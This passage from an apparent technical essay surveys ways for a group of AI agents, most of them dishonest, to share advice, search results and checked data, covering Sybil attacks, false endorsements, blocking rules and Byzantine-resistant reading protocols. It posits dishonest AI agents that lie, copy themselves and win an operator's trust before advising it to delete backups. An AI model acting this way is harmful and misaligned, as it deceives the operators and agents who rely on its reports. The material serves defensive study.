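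Sharing is worthwhile only if there are enough experts to make searching alone hard. If ten of 100 users are honest, the break-even point is about 13 experts, again leaving out constant factors. Below that, an honest user does better by ignoring the board. A single honest user among 99 dishonest ones should ignore it however many experts there are, because there is no other honest user to learn from.

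*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) obtains a better bound by using a network of relationships, such as friendships. The bound depends on how many of the honest users' links lead to dishonest users, which may be far fewer than the dishonest share of the population would suggest. It can be useful from a user's first decision. AI agents have no such friendships, but an operator might link agents that the same team installed, if dishonest agents cannot fake those links.

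### When dishonest users are also trading partners

In the economy of favours described earlier, dishonest users can post false reports, accept favours without returning them, and deny having received them. A single encounter proves nothing, because even a real favour may bring no benefit.

Christiano's protocol keeps a table with the probability that each pair of users will deal with each other. Every entry starts at 1. As reports come in, a learning algorithm raises the probabilities within groups that do well together and lowers the probabilities between those groups and outsiders.

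The protocol also gives every user an account and moves credit from the partner who gained more to the one who gained less. It scores an encounter by averaging the two partners' payoffs, weighted by their balances. The account of a user who only takes is soon almost empty, so that user's gains hardly count as a reason for further encounters.

Over k encounters per user, each dishonest user can cause the honest users a combined loss of at most about ρk^(2/3), where ρ is the value of a successful favour. Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a loss below the order of ρk^(1/2). For 1,000 encounters, these bounds are about 100ρ and 32ρ, ignoring constant factors. The lower limit is due to chance. In k coin tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half by something like √k, so a user who withholds about that many favours looks like an honest user with bad luck.

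Christiano expects that a better protocol could probably reach the lower limit. The number of encounters needed before the guarantee becomes positive would then grow with 1/α⁴ instead of 1/α⁶. If one user in ten is honest, that factor is ten thousand instead of a million. He estimated that, in settings he considered plausible, this and a related improvement could reduce the number of encounters needed per user from tens of thousands to hundreds.

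Under the halving rule, doubling the pool added only one mistake. Here, every additional dishonest user does some harm, because honest users have to deal with it to find out how it behaves. The total harm depends on the number of dishonest users, not on how much false data they send, so an attacker gains little by sending a million false reports from one account and more by opening a thousand accounts. Christiano acknowledges that his bounds are too weak to deter an attacker who can create accounts easily. This is a concern with AI agents because they are easy to copy. He suggests requiring a deposit from new users and returning it after they have behaved well.

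Christiano also considered a dishonest user who can inflict one enormous loss, of a size ρ* that never occurs between honest users. He left this problem open, hoping at best to bound the total loss at the order of ρ*N, or roughly one such loss per user.

### One mistake that cannot be undone

Even one such mistake may do serious harm. Suppose the ninety dishonest agents give the shop's operator perfect advice for a year, so the operator strikes nobody off. Then the operator asks whether it is safe to delete the old backups. The ninety say yes, the ten honest agents say no, and the operator follows the majority and loses the shop's data. The halving rule's guarantee still holds, since the operator has made one mistake and the limit is three. The weighted version fails too, because all the weights are still equal, and a random pick would choose a dishonest agent nine times in ten.

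*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) traces the problem to the usual aim of learning theory, which is to make the average regret per decision approach zero. A learner can achieve that while making arbitrarily harmful mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead consider the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the probabilities for the separate rounds. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days.

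A learner cannot use trial and error when the first failure is final, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The researchers assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They proved that even under this assumption, a learner must in general either keep asking at a constant rate or, in the worst case, face near-certain catastrophe that the mentor could always avoid.

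A learner can do better when the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless. Any finite list of rules for yes-or-no decisions is such a class, because the halving rule can learn it. For these classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that becomes almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to learners that must also earn rewards in a world where their actions have lasting effects. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

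The mentor is a trusted component, and the operator has none among the 100 agents. With an outside mentor who always knows the right answer, a cautious form of the halving rule would avoid all mistakes. The operator acts only when all the agents on the list agree, and otherwise asks the mentor before acting and strikes off the agents who were wrong. If the ten honest agents are always right, unanimous advice is right too. Each question removes at least one dishonest agent, so the operator asks at most 90 questions. Preventing every mistake is much more demanding than limiting mistakes to three, and the maximum number of questions grows in direct proportion to the number of dishonest agents. If the honest agents sometimes err, the operator may strike them off as well, and the rule no longer guarantees that mistakes are avoided.

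### Applying this to AI advisers

A record is useful only if the same agent gives advice many times on similar questions, as with daily traffic forecasts but not a database migration that happens once in five years. The name on the record must also keep referring to the same program. If an attacker can restart a discredited agent under a new name, the agent's weight returns to 1. Littlestone and Warmuth's bound allows the operator to start newcomers at a lower weight, but the operator will then make more mistakes if the only reliable agent is a newcomer.

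The operator must also see the outcomes. Traffic is visible the next day, but a weakness that a dishonest agent hides in software may go unnoticed for months, during which the agent's record looks perfect. Users of Christiano's expert algorithm must also see how the experts they did not choose would have done.

If users see only the result of their own choice, sharing can become almost useless. In his dissertation, Christiano constructed a case in which each user chooses among S options S/2 times. For some group of users, one option would have caused no losses, yet under any algorithm the group loses a fixed fraction of the most it could have lost. With 100 options, each user makes 50 decisions and the group still loses that fraction. Sharing still helps when there are many experts but only a few possible actions, such as renting a server or not. Agents also do better if they can test an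 option before acting on it.

Finally, the operator must be able to bear the losses while the agents build up their records. Renting an unnecessary server costs a day's fee, so the operator can leave that decision to the weighted vote from the start. But no record of good traffic forecasts justifies letting the same vote decide whether to delete the only backup. If the operator first stores another copy where none of the agents can reach it, bad advice to delete the backup wastes only the time needed to restore the data.

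## A shared board of mostly false reports

An agent that can test an option before relying on it does not need to know which advisers were right in the past. Suppose the online shop has lost its customer list, and exactly one of 10,000 unlabelled backup archives contains a copy. Each of the 100 agents needs the list for its own work. Opening an archive takes a minute and shows whether the list is in it. The agents post their results on a public board, but the ninety dishonest ones can post whatever they like.

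Awerbuch, Patt-Shamir and colleagues studied boards of this kind in *Adaptive Collaboration in Peer-to-Peer Systems*. They took the idea from eBay, where buyers and sellers rate one another after a sale, and groups of fraudsters can post false ratings to draw others into bad deals. In their model, n agents look for a good object, and a fraction β of the objects are good. Reading the board is free, but each test costs one unit. Each agent tests one object per round and posts the result, until it finds a good one. Every post is marked with the poster's identity and the time, and nobody can erase it.

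As in the factoring task, dishonest agents can only make an honest agent waste time on tests that fail. They cannot make it accept a wrong answer, no matter how many of them there are.

This protection depends on what counts as good. One test settles whether an archive contains the list. If the agents wanted the fastest of 10,000 servers, a test could show that one server answers in 40 milliseconds, but not whether another would answer in 30. The agents have a local check only if they can judge each object by itself, for instance against a known threshold. Without one, Awerbuch and colleagues count an object as good if it is in the top fraction β, and an agent cannot be sure that it has found a good object.

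### The least a search can cost

An agent that opens archives at random, without using the board, needs 10,000 tests on average, or about a week. Ten honest agents that knew one another could share the work, at about 1,000 tests each, or 17 hours. Never opening the same archive twice would roughly halve both figures. In general, finding a good object takes about 1/β tests, and αn honest agents can share them, so each needs on the order of 1/(αβn). Awerbuch and colleagues proved that no method can do better.

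Once one honest agent has found the list, the others still have to work out which post to believe. This takes each of them on the order of 1/α or 1/β further tests, whichever is smaller. In the example, that is about 10 tests each.

The proof, like Christiano's example, uses equal camps. Suppose an honest newcomer finds the 100 agents divided into ten camps of ten, each reporting that a different archive contains the list and the others don't. The board looks the same whichever camp is honest, so the newcomer can only open the archives one by one. The right archive is equally likely to come at any point in whatever order it chooses, so it needs 5.5 tests on average. With 1/α camps, the average is slightly more than half of 1/α.

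The bound also involves 1/β because camps can disagree completely only if good objects are rare. If one archive in four contained the list, at most four camps could praise entirely different archives. A newcomer could then ignore the board and find the list in about four tests.

Christiano's users could find their camp much more easily because they saw how every expert would have done in each round, while a test here reveals the contents of only one archive.

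### How DISTILL narrows the candidates

Awerbuch and colleagues designed an algorithm called DISTILL that comes close to these limits. It counts only positive reports, and allows each agent to endorse just one object. They introduce it with a simplified version in which there are as many objects as agents, one object is good, and only √n of the n agents are dishonest. With 10,000 archives and 10,000 agents, 100 of them dishonest, it works as follows:

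1. Each agent tests two archives at random. The 9,900 honest agents carry out 19,800 tests, so the chance that at least one of them finds the list is about 86%.
2. Only archives with at least one endorsement remain candidates. The dishonest agents can endorse at most 100 wrong ones, which leaves no more than 101. Each honest agent tests two of these at random, and nearly 200 of them find the list and endorse the right archive.
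3. Only archives with at least 50 endorsements remain. The dishonest agents have 100 endorsements in all, enough to keep two wrong archives in the running. Each honest agent tests the remaining three at most.

An honest agent needs at most seven tests if every phase succeeds. If the first phase misses the right archive, the agents can start again. The procedure would fail if dishonest agents could endorse as many archives as they liked, because they could then keep all 10,000 on the list.

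When more agents are dishonest, the full algorithm lengthens each stage to about 1/α rounds so that the honest agents have time to influence the list. An object stays on the list only if it receives at least half the endorsements expected for a good object in that stage. In every second test, an agent ignores the list and tries an object endorsed by a randomly chosen agent. This helps the last few honest agents, which might otherwise wait for votes from agents that have already finished. Once five of the ten honest agents in the example have endorsed the right archive, a random agent's endorsement is right at least one time in 20. An agent still searching then needs to try about 20 random endorsements, which takes 40 tests in all.

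When there are as many objects as agents, the cost per honest agent is at most on the order of (1/α) log n / log log n. If only √n of the agents are dishonest, this cost stays constant as the group grows.

The voting stages make little difference in a group with only ten honest agents. Each agent can endorse only one archive, so there are never more than 90 false endorsements, and an honest agent could test every endorsed archive once. *Tell Me Who I Am* (Alon, Awerbuch and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier result which suggests that about a third as many tests are enough. If some object would satisfy every agent in a group P, the group needs on the order of m + n log |P| tests in total, where m is the number of objects, n is the number of all agents, and |P| is the size of the group. Without constant factors, and with logarithms to base 2, this comes to 10,000 + 332 tests in the example,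 or about 1,033 for each honest agent. Nearly all of these are needed for the search itself, and the ninety liars add only about 33 tests per honest agent.

The agents outside P may be honest but disagree because they have different tastes or needs. Alon and colleagues study this case, which arises, for example, when a server is fast from Europe but slow from Asia. An agent has to test less for itself when a larger group shares its needs.

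### Unknown shares, bad reviews and rankings

DISTILL requires the honest share, α, as an input because α determines how long each stage must last. When α is unknown, Awerbuch and colleagues have the agents guess it repeatedly. The agents first assume that everyone is honest, then half, then a quarter, and so on, and double the length of the run each time. They know that a guess has failed if they still have no good object. In the example, they would succeed by the fifth guess, 1/16. All the runs together take at most twice as long as the last one, but each run must be longer by a factor of about log n to make success nearly certain.

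If tests differ in price, the agents can sort the objects into price classes, each twice as expensive as the one before, and search the cheapest class first. An honest agent may also endorse a wrong object by mistake, as long as the rules allow each agent more than one endorsement and at least one of the honest agent's endorsements is right.

DISTILL ignores negative reports. An honest report that an archive is empty would save others a test, but a dishonest agent can make the same report about the archive that contains the list. Awerbuch and colleagues left open whether negative reports could help at all ("Is slander useless?"). Yu, Shi and colleagues later proved in *DSybil* that, in a related problem with repeated recommendations, negative votes cannot reduce the number of bad recommendations by more than a constant factor.

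The search for a fast server needs a different stopping rule, because an agent cannot tell from a single test whether a server is among the best. Each agent endorses the fastest server it has tested so far and changes its endorsement when it finds a faster one. The agents must know β in advance, and they stop after a fixed number of rounds, on the order of log n/(αβn) + log n/α. By then, every honest agent has very probably tested a good server. A dishonest agent can claim that a slow server answers in 5 milliseconds, but any agent that tests the server will see that the claim is false.

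### When one test proves little

Many tests give a different result each time. Suppose each agent now runs its own shop and chooses which of 1,000 adverts to show each visitor. Whether one visitor clicks reveals little about an advert. Researchers call repeated choice among options with random rewards a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, extended the search for good products to this setting, for groups in which a fixed fraction of users is honest.

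In *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) studied agents that tell each other only the names of their favourite options. There are n honest agents, m dishonest ones and K options. Each honest agent permanently explores its own share of about K/n options. From time to time it also asks a randomly chosen agent for a recommendation, tries that option, and drops the worse of its two most recent additions. If every agent is honest, the best option eventually reaches all of them, and each has to examine only about K/n options thoroughly instead of all K.

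The saving is large because a thorough examination takes many tries. If 85% of visitors click one advert and 95% click the best one, an agent serving ten million visitors needs roughly 1,600 tries to rule out the worse advert. An agent working alone has to do this for all 999 inferior adverts.

A single dishonest agent can cancel the saving by recommending adverts at random. Every honest agent eventually receives every bad advert and has to examine it. Vial and colleagues proved that the long-run regret then grows as fast as if each agent worked alone, no matter how many honest agents there are.

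Their remedy is to block agents that give bad advice. If a recommended option does not become an agent's most-used one in the next period, the agent ignores whoever recommended it for a while. A bad recommendation in period 10 blocks the recommender until period 100, the next one until period 10,000, and the one after that until period 100 million. Blocks are short at first because honest agents also recommend bad options until they have enough data. Later, when honest agents know the best option, the blocks are so long that each dishonest agent can get only a few more bad recommendations considered. Vial and colleagues compare this to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for repeated offences.

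As a result, regret grows in proportion to m + K/n instead of K. With 90 dishonest agents, ten honest ones and 1,000 adverts, m + K/n is 90 + 100 = 190, compared with 1,000 for an agent alone. The constant in the proof raises the 190 to about 380 if blocks lengthen as described. Without that constant, sharing remains worthwhile with up to about 900 dishonest agents, or 90 for every honest one. Beyond that, the long-run bound is the same as for working alone.

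Vial and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid the term m. A dishonest agent can give perfect advice until late in the process, and an honest agent that blocked it earlier would have to block honest colleagues as well. The agents must also know a lower limit on the number of honest agents. If they overestimate it, their shares will be too small, and the best advert may not be in any honest agent's share.

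The guarantee also allows for start-up regret, which does not grow with time but can be enormous. If each agent explores 100 adverts and the best is ten percentage points ahead, one term in the bound on this regret is on the order of 10³² with the settings Vial and colleagues used in their simulations. The guarantee is therefore uninformative over any realistic period, and the simulations are a better guide. With 25 honest agents, ten dishonest ones and 100 options, blocking led to less than half the regret of the same method without blocking. Regret was closer to that of agents that knew from the start whom to ignore than to that of agents working alone. But most of the agents in this test were honest, so it does not show how well blocking works against a nine-to-one dishonest majority.

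### Blocking the wrong agents

Blocking can also separate honest agents from one another. In *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022) studied groups in which each agent can talk only to certain neighbours. They placed the honest agents in a line and connected one dishonest agent to all of them. The dishonest agent recommends a mediocre option to an honest agent that so far knows only bad ones. When an honest neighbour soon recommends a bad option in good faith, the agent blocks that neighbour. Before the block ends, the dishonest agent repeats the trick further along the line. As a result, the time it takes news of the best option to reach the end of the line is doubly exponential in the number of agents.

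A revised rule has an agent block a neighbour only if the recommended option does badly and the agent has not recently changed its own favourite. An agent still revising its own view has little reason to block others for theirs. Under this rule, an agent's long-run regret depends only on how many of its neighbours are dishonest. An honest agent with 18 dishonest neighbours would have a factor of 18 + 100 = 118, even if the whole group has 90 dishonest agents.

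Both blocking rules require an agent to try a recommended option itself. In *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025), agents share their measured rewards instead. Each agent sorts its neighbours' reports, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. This saves far more work when most neighbours are honest, because an agent can use their data without repeating their tests. But it works only if fewer than half of the neighbours are dishonest and the agents know an upper bound on that fraction. If 90 out of 100 reports are false, most of those left after discarding the extremes are false too.

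### What copying does to the honest share

DISTILL limits each identity to one endorsement, and blocking punishes an identity for bad advice. Neither limits how many identities an attacker can have. Security researchers call an attack with many false identities a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent using three identities to post good reports about a fourth.

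Suppose the attacker in the running example adds copies of its agents while the number of honest agents stays at ten. The table shows the effect, leaving out constant factors.

| Dishonest identities | Dishonest per honest agent | Tests to find the archive, 1/(αβn) | Tests to identify the right post, 1/α | Regret factor with blocking, for 1,000 adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 1,000 | 10 | 190 |
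| 990 | 99 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 9,990 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99,990 | 9,999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Copies do not make the archive harder to find, because the number of honest agents, αn, stays at ten. But the number of tests needed to identify the right post grows in proportion to the number of identities. With about 100,000 identities, the board is useless, because an agent could find the list alone in the same number of tests. More copies can do little further harm, because an honest agent that uses every second test for its own search needs at most about twice as many tests as if it had ignored the board.

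The operator could also copy agents, but without knowing which are honest it would have to copy all of them. Ten copies of each would leave α at 0.1 and reduce the search to 100 tests per honest agent, but the total number of tests would stay the same.

Creating identities for AI agents can take almost no effort. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. Many of these owners may have meant no harm, but an attacker could have used the same method.

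False identities already distort agent ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry in which users rate AI agents. Among rated agents on the Ethereum blockchain that had a valid entry and offered a service, 81% had received ratings that the researchers flagged as coming from false identities. When the researchers removed the flagged ratings from agents that also had other ratings, the median score fell by 15.9 points.

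Giving newcomers little influence does not solve the problem. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a shared knowledge base in which new agents start with the smallest possible weight, but an attacker's influence can still grow in proportion to the number of identities it creates. The paper therefore recommends limiting how fast operators can register agents and charging a registration fee. Online services can sometimes require proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through a body scan. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no such test works for AI agents, which have no body.

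The operator of the 100 agents has a simpler option, because it launches them itself. It can issue exactly 100 signing keys and have the board reject any post without one. If a dishonest agent then makes a thousand copies of itself, the copies share one key and can give only one endorsement between them. An open board has nobody who can limit keys this way. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites a result by the computer scientist John Douceur that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic assumptions without a central authority to vouch for identities.

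### Trust based on an agent's own tests

Prost also cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that a reputation score cannot withstand Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike. An attacker can copy the whole network using false identities, and the copy of the most respected member must then receive the same score as the original. Some scores calculated from one agent's point of view can withstand the attack, because that agent knows which tests it ran itself.

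DSybil, the system of Yu and colleagues, takes this approach. In each round, a user wants one good item from a new collection, such as a news story worth reading, and other identities have endorsed some of the items. The user keeps a private trust score for every identity, starting at zero. The system works as follows:

1. If the endorsers of some item have enough trust between them, the user picks that item. If no item qualifies, the user picks one at random.
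2. If the item is bad, the user halves the trust of everyone who endorsed it.
3. If a randomly picked item is good, its endorsers gain trust. Those with none share a small fixed amount, and then the trust of every endorser doubles.
4. If an item picked for its trusted endorsers is good, nobody gains trust.

The last rule keeps false identities from earning trust by endorsing items that the user would have picked anyway. Because newcomers share a fixed amount, a million of them together receive no more than ten would.

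The total number of bad picks is at most on the order of D log M. D is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose endorsements together cover a large part of the good items, and M is the largest number of false identities that endorse any one item. If half of all items are good and five honest users cover 60% of the good ones, the bound is about 530 bad picks when up to 10,000 false identities endorse an item. With ten billion, a million times as many, it is about 1,200. Yu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on D log M by more than a constant factor.

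The system was tested on a year of votes from the news site Digg, where a story had 1,239 honest votes on average. Even with ten billion false votes per story, only about 12% of the recommendations were bad. This fell to 4% if the user had used the system for a month before the attack began.

Honest users protect one another mainly by voting often. If each honest user votes on ten times as many items, D falls to about a tenth, and so does the loss. Having ten copies of every honest user, each casting the same votes, would only subtract log 10 from log M. So a few honest AI agents with long voting records give more protection than a crowd of new ones.

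DSybil still needs some limit on M. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring every identity to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once an item has attracted about a billion votes. An attacker would then need about a million machines to cast ten billion votes.

None of this helps much with the lost customer list. Agents build trust over many rounds in which a fair share of the items is good. The bound on bad picks is proportional to 1/p, where p is that share. With one good archive in 10,000, an agent would have to search about as long as it would alone before it had reason to trust anyone. For a single search of this kind, the operator has to limit the number of identities before the search begins.

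## Dividing the reading of a trusted source

The search for the customer list ended as soon as an agent opened the right archive, but other tasks require every answer. Suppose a reference work makes a million claims, each citing an original document, and the 100 agents check the citations. To check a claim, an agent opens the document and looks for the cited words. Every agent needs the full list of results for its own work, but ninety of them report false results.

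Augustine and colleagues study this task in what they call the data retrieval model. A source holds n facts, each a yes or a no, and k agents can read it but not change it. Reading a fact takes many more resources than sending a message to another agent. At the end, every honest agent must hold a correct copy of the whole list. They measure the work as the largest number of facts that any honest agent has to read itself.

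The model comes from blockchain oracles, networks of computers that fetch outside information, such as share prices, for programs on a blockchain. *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Computing on External Data* (Augustine, Biju and colleagues, 2024) points out that in the leading oracle networks every computer reads all the data itself, and the fees grow with use.

### Why liars cannot prevent a right answer

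An honest agent that checks all million claims itself has the correct list even if the other 99 agents are dishonest, so the safe ratio for 100 agents is 99 dishonest to 1 honest, the highest possible. The limits on Byzantine agreement do not apply here because dishonest agents cannot forge what is in the documents.

How much work the agents can save by sharing remains uncertain. If the dishonest agents do nothing, the αk honest ones must read all n facts between them, or n/(αk) each. That is 100,000 checks for each of the ten honest agents in the example. They could reach this minimum if they knew which agents were honest, but they don't, so they have to guard against false reports.

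### Blacklisting agents caught in a lie

The simplest method in the 2024 paper goes through the claims one at a time:

1. Each agent makes a private random draw to decide whether to check the claim. The odds make it very likely that at least ρ honest agents will do so.
2. These agents check the claim and send everyone the result in the same round. Dishonest agents may send false results.
3. If one answer has fewer than ρ votes, it must be false, so an agent accepts the other.
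4. If both answers have at least ρ votes, the agent checks the claim itself. It then blacklists everyone who voted for the wrong answer, which means that it ignores them from then on.

If ρ is 5, the dishonest agents have to use up five agents to force one extra check, so 90 of them can force at most 18 extra checks on any honest agent. A higher ρ lowers this limit, but more honest agents then have to check every claim. With the best choice of ρ, each honest agent makes on the order of n log n/(αk) + √n reads, treating α as fixed in the second term.

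The agents must report a fact in the same round they read it because the researchers assume an attacker who can take over agents during the run, up to a fixed total. If an agent waited until the next round to report, the attacker could take it over first.

*Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Byzantine Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their 2024 work, removes the √n term. Its method starts with few checkers for each claim and adds more only if the answer is disputed. In each further phase, undecided agents double their chance of checking the claim, and a false answer needs twice as many votes to keep the dispute going. A longer dispute therefore exposes more liars. At nine dishonest agents per honest one, the proof shows that lies cause at most 144 extra checks per honest agent, however long the list is. The remaining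 checks come from reading the list itself and from the duplication needed in case too few honest agents happen to draw a claim.

Blacklisting can be permanent here, unlike the blocks for recommending bad adverts, because a false report almost certainly comes from a dishonest agent. An honest agent reports only what it has read or reliably inferred.

### Sorting rival versions with a decision tree

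The agents can also divide the list into long passages. Each agent picks one at random, reads all of it and sends everyone its contents. Suppose an agent receives four versions of a passage with eight claims:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
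| D | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The agent looks for the first claim on which the versions differ. This is claim 2, where A and B have "no" and C and D have "yes". A and B differ on claim 6, and C and D differ on claim 8. The agent now has a decision tree with three questions, and it checks claims 2, 6 and 8 in the documents. If the results are yes, no and yes, claim 2 rules out A and B, and claim 8 rules out C. This leaves only D, after three checks instead of eight.

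In general, separating s versions takes s − 1 readings, no matter how long the passage is, because each reading splits one group of versions into two. The agent can request all the readings at once. If it had requested them one at a time, it could have skipped claim 6 in the example.

The method works only if one of the versions is correct. If the true list matched D except for a "yes" on claim 4, the three checks would still lead to D, and the agent would accept a false entry.

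To keep the true version without keeping too many false ones, agents discard any version that too few agents have sent. Suppose 10,000 agents, 1,000 of them honest, divide the million claims into ten passages of 100,000. About 100 honest agents read each passage. If agents keep only versions with at least 50 senders, the chance of losing any true version is less than one in a million. Each agent may send only one version, so the 9,000 dishonest agents can keep at most 180 false versions from being discarded. An honest agent therefore makes 100,000 checks for its own passage and at most 180 more to settle all the others.

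With many more agents, the passages can be shorter, but each agent has more of them to settle. Augustine and colleagues reduce this work by joining passages in pairs over several rounds. In each round, each agent picks one of these joined passages at random, settles its two halves with decision trees and sends out the result. After the first round, each agent makes an average of at most 4/α readings per round, or 40 if one agent in ten is honest. The method needs no blacklist, and it works even if different agents are dishonest in each round.

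### How much sharing saves

Each honest agent makes at most on the order of n log n/(αk) readings with the improved blacklisting method, and the same bound holds on average for the method of joining passages. This is the minimum multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and log₂ n is about 20 for a million facts. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Agents | Honest agents | Minimum, n/(αk) | Multiplied by 20 |
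|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

For 100 agents, the bound is twice the length of the list, so it doesn't guarantee any reduction in reading. For 10,000 agents with the same honest share, each honest agent would read only 2% of the list.

The constants can change this picture considerably. With constants included, the 2024 paper's proof for the simple blacklisting method guarantees only that an honest agent among 10,000 agents makes at most about 266,000 checks. The constants in the proof for the improved blacklisting method are even larger.

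Small groups can save some work if they accept a higher risk of failure. Suppose the 100 agents divide the list into two passages and keep every version they receive. The true version of a passage is missing only if all ten honest agents pick the other passage, and the chance that this happens to one of the two is about 0.2%. If neither true version is missing, each honest agent needs at most 500,090 checks. The bound guarantees no saving here because it requires a far smaller chance of failure.

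The number of honest agents matters much more than their share. If an attacker added 90,000 copies of dishonest agents to the group of 10,000, they could raise the number of false versions from 180 to 1,980, but an honest agent's work would grow by less than 2%. The same copies would make a search on a shared board take much more work. But the agents must know roughly how many of them are honest. If there were only 300 honest agents instead of 1,000, about 30 would read each passage, and the others would discard the true version because it had fewer than 50 senders.

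### What the savings depend on

When dishonest agents outnumber honest ones nine to one, this reduction in reading requires random choices. If a fixed plan determines who reads what, the attacker can corrupt every agent assigned to a particular fact. With 90 dishonest agents among 100, at least 91 agents must therefore read each fact, and the average agent reads at least 91% of the list. Augustine and colleagues proved that the amount of reading in any deterministic method is at least proportional to the number of facts multiplied by the dishonest share. Such methods still reduce reading when few agents are dishonest. With ten dishonest agents among 100, a committee of 21 can read each fact, and the others accept an answer that 11 members report. Each agent then reads 21% of the list.

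The agents also need more than one round. In a single round, they read, exchange messages once and must then decide, so they cannot go back to the source to settle a contradiction. Augustine and colleagues proved that if slightly less than half of the agents are dishonest, every such method fails with probability at least about 16% in the worst case, even if every agent reads all but one of the facts. The decision-tree method avoids the problem with a second round of reading.

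Finally, messages must arrive within a known time, as in signed broadcast. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which messages can be delayed for any length of time. In a group of 100 agents, 90 of them dishonest, an honest agent cannot safely wait for more than nine others, because the rest may never send anything. The nine it hears from may all be dishonest. If at least half of the agents are dishonest, any method will sometimes force an honest agent to read more than half of the list, and a deterministic method will force it to read everything.

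Sharing works better in such networks when most agents are honest. If 6,000 of 10,000 are honest, an agent can wait for about 6,000 reports, of which at most 4,000 are dishonest. That leaves at least 2,000 honest reports, which is enough to reduce the number of readings to about 10,000, again ignoring constant factors.

### Research agents and original documents

The method suits research agents only if all honest agents get the same result from the same check. Whether a document contains a certain sentence is a matter of fact, but honest agents may disagree about whether that sentence supports a claim. Even if an agent misreads only one claim in 10,000, it makes about ten mistakes in a passage of 100,000 claims. Almost no two honest agents would then send the same version, and fewer than 50 would send the true one. With blacklisting, other agents could stop trusting an honest agent after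 a single mistake. An exact text search by an ordinary program is therefore a better check than a language model's judgement.

Whether the agents should share the reading also depends on who pays for it. The 1,000 honest agents in the larger group make about 100 million checks in total, although one reliable program could do the job with a million. An operator who owns all the agents would do better to run such a program and give the agents its results. Sharing makes more sense when the agents belong to different organisations that pay for their own reading and do not trust one another's programs.

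An editor may only want to know whether any citation is false. If 1% of the citations are false, an agent that checks them at random finds a false one after about 100 checks. It can tell the others which one, and each can confirm this with one check. Augustine and colleagues show that agents can share this kind of search even when most of them are dishonest.

All these guarantees fail if someone can alter the source. If an attacker changes a document before anyone reads it, every honest agent finds the same false text and they all agree on a wrong result. Reading the whole archive does not help. If the attacker changes the document partway through the reading, the agents that read it later will blacklist those that correctly reported the original. A source that shows different text to different agents can also make them disagree. Even legitimate changes are a problem, and Augustine and colleagues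 leave open how to handle data that changes over time, such as share prices.

Separate copies of the source offer some protection. *Failure-Resilient and Verifiable Distributed Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Retrieval* (2026) describes tests of a search system that keeps three copies of its data. When only a corrupted copy was available, a system that accepted a single answer returned a fabricated result for every query. A system that required two matching answers accepted none of the fabrications and still returned trusted results when a minority of the copies was corrupted. But this again requires an honest majority, now among the copies, because the system will accept a false answer if two of the three are corrupt and both give it.

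The operator can also record a cryptographic hash of each document before the work begins. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and in practice nobody can change the text without changing the code. Before relying on a document, an agent can recalculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the attacker cannot alter the recorded hashes, this check reveals later changes to the document, but not an error or forgery that was there from the start.

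## Training on mostly untrusted data with a small trusted sample

An agent can check whether a document contains a sentence by reading the document. But AI systems also learn things that no document records, which they must infer from many examples, none of which proves much by itself. Suppose a factory wants to know what a defect-free circuit board looks like on average, so that it can later spot faulty ones. Each of the 100 agents sends 1,000 photographs, supposedly of defect-free boards, with 10,000 pixels each. Lighting and position vary, so even a genuine photograph differs from the average. The ninety dishonest agents send forgeries.

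### Why averages and medians fail

If a pixel's true average brightness is 100, and the ten honest agents report 100 while the other ninety report 200, the average is 190 and the median is 200. A rule that picks the report closest to its neighbours also picks 200, because the false reports are identical. *FedLAD* (2025) describes tests in which 20 to 80% of the contributors were hostile. Attacks on every established method in the comparison succeeded far more often once more than half the contributors were hostile.

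The attackers can also imitate the style of the honest photographs and brighten all of their own by the same amount, which is subtler than outvoting. This gives them a complete and consistent false dataset, and nothing in the photographs shows which set is real. Ninety dishonest agents can supply nine such sets, like the rival camps on the shared board, so a learner may need to keep ten possible answers.

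### A short list with one good answer

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, therefore allow the learner to return several candidates, as long as at least one is accurate. This is called list-decodable learning. For estimating an average, their result has three conditions:

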